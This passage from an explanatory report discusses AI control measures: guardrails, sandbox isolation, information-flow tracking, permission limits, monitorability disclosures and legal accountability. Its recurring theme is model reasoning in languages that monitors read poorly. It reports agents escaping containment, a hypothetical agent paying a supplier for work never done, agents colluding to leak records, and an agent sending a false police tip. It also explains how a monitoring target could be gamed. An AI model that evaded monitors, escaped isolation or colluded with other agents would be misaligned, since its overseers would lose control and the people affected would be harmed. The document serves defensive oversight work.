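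Vassilev (2026), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reached a similar conclusion about chatbots, proving that every set of guardrails has a prompt that can break it. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails for each one found, and designing systems to limit the damage and recover quickly.

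### Isolation

Isolation limits damage by running the model where it can reach only certain files, programs and networks. These limits are the same whether the model reasons in English, Amharic or gibberish. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes isolating models with a hypervisor, which is software that runs other software inside a closed virtual computer. The paper proposes designing the hypervisor and the hardware together, so that a model could not learn enough about either to escape, and adding physical measures such as disconnecting the network cables.

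Current products usually leave much of the work of isolating agents to the customer. *Beyond Training* compared four AI vendors and found that only OpenAI offered its own isolated environment for agents as a product, while the other three gave customers guidance on building one. Anthropic, for example, supplies a sample container for its computer-use tool, but customers have to set up the isolation themselves.

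Isolation also fails in practice. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all announced serious containment failures within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. The failures included the July breach in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems. If experienced developers can't reliably contain their agents, many of their customers probably can't either.

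### Tracking what a model's output may influence

A useful agent has to affect something outside its isolated environment, and information-flow tracking controls what it can affect. The system labels data as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from untrusted data is also untrusted. A rule might allow untrusted data to appear in a draft email but not to determine who receives a payment. If an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction in Turkish to send someone money, the rule blocks the payment without anyone having to understand the instruction.

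A developer worried about the model itself can label everything it writes as untrusted. The model can then influence important actions only through an approved check, such as a person's confirmation.

A system that tracks only copied data can miss a model's indirect influence. Suppose a program pays a fixed supplier whenever the model's output contains "yes". The payment details contain none of the model's text, so the system may treat the payment as trusted, even though the model's output determined whether it happened. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES, an earlier tracking system, has this gap in its confidentiality guarantee.

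The paper proves a stronger property, called noninterference, for programs written in its own small language for AI agents. Roughly, changing the untrusted data must not change the probability of any trusted result. The guarantee does not cover information revealed by whether a program finishes. It applies to every agent that can be written in the language and treats the model as an unpredictable component whose text nobody has to interpret.

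A system that applies these labels strictly may be of little use. If an agent reads twenty trusted documents and one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is labeled untrusted. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, from Microsoft, calls this too conservative and proposes keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. That makes the agent more useful, but the system has to estimate which inputs those are, and the estimate can be wrong.

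*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) describes a broader drawback. People use language models partly because the models respond to unfamiliar instructions and arguments, so limiting what can influence a model may also limit what it helps people discover.

### Harmful actions within the limits

Isolation and tracking cannot separate harmful actions from harmless ones when the rules permit both. Suppose a company lets an agent pay approved suppliers up to $5,000 a day, and the agent pays one of them $4,000 for work the supplier never did. The tool, recipient and amount are all within the rules, as they would be for a genuine invoice. The clearest sign of a problem may be a sentence in the agent's trace, which the company may miss if it is in a language the monitor reads badly.

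The limit is still valuable because, if the company checks its accounts every 30 days, it can lose at most $150,000 before it notices. It could lower the daily limit or have a person approve each payment. But approval would again require someone who can read the language of the invoice and the agent's explanation.

Permissions that are safe for each agent can also be unsafe in combination. For example, one agent might be able to read customer records but not send messages, while another can send messages but not read the records. Each may be harmless alone, but if they can talk to each other, they can leak the records. Franco and Gershenson prove the general point that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. A developer therefore has to apply limits to the whole group, including messages between agents.

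### What developers could disclose

A developer needs to know where its monitoring is weak to decide where to set stricter limits, and outsiders need similar information to judge whether it has set them there. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., AISI, May 2026), a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, recommends that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight relies on. Language would be fairly easy to include. OpenAI has already published the share of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens that are in non-Latin scripts.

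A fuller report could include the following figures.

| Figure | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of reasoning in each language, by language of prompt | Which traces staff and users can read | An average can hide a short but important passage |
| Share of text that a language detector can't identify | Possible drift | Formulas and code also confuse detectors, and odd uses of English words don't |
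| Share of planted misbehaviour the monitor catches in each language | How much monitoring weakens outside English | Planted cases may be easier than real ones |
| Number of reviewers who read each language | Whether a person can check an alert | One part-time reviewer may count as coverage |

These figures would be most useful if the developer ran the same tasks on each new model and reported the change. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, and this comparison would show the effect of at least some of those decisions before release. Publishing totals rather than the traces themselves also avoids much of the pressure to sanitise the traces.

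Making one of the figures a target would be riskier. If a regulator required 99% of reasoning to be in English, a developer could meet the requirement by training with a language consistency reward, and traces full of meaningless English phrases would pass. The share of planted misbehaviour that a monitor catches would be a better target, although a developer could raise it by choosing easy cases.

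Developers currently disclose trends mostly in general terms. 蕃新聞 quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that internal evaluations show the company is becoming less able to monitor models through their traces. In the quoted statement, he doesn't say whether the decline differs between languages.

### Accountability after something goes wrong

*Suspicious Minds*, a November 2026 article by O'Keefe and Winter in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. O'Keefe and Winter begin with the incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face breach, which they call a "conspiracy", and a false tip that one of Anthropic's agents sent to a police department.

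Calling something a conspiracy implies that those involved shared a plan. Investigators would look for evidence of that plan in human suspects' messages and notes. For AI agents, the closest equivalents are their traces and the messages they send each other. If those were in a mixture of languages, the investigation would depend on translation, and each side could dispute the meaning of an important sentence. If the wording had drifted, there might be no expert who could settle the dispute.

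The law can make a company pay for harm its product causes without anyone having to prove intent or explain why the harm happened. Such a rule would work however the model reasons. But deciding whether the company was careless, or how to prevent a repeat, usually requires knowing what went wrong and what the company could have noticed.

Existing rules contain little about reasoning traces. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be sufficiently transparent but doesn't specify reasoning traces as the way to achieve this, as 蕃新聞 points out. Jankov and Piernot write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation legally required to explain an automated decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. Their example is a hiring filter that rejects a candidate. An employer using another company's model may have only an English summary of the model's reasoning, even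 if the original was partly in Chinese.

A rule could require developers to keep the original trace for a fixed period, along with any translation the monitor used, and to give both to investigators after a serious incident. Investigators could then have the original retranslated to find out whether the monitor missed a warning because of a bad translation or the trace contained no warning. Developers would not have to publish their traces, but they would have to store a great deal of text, some of it containing users' private information.
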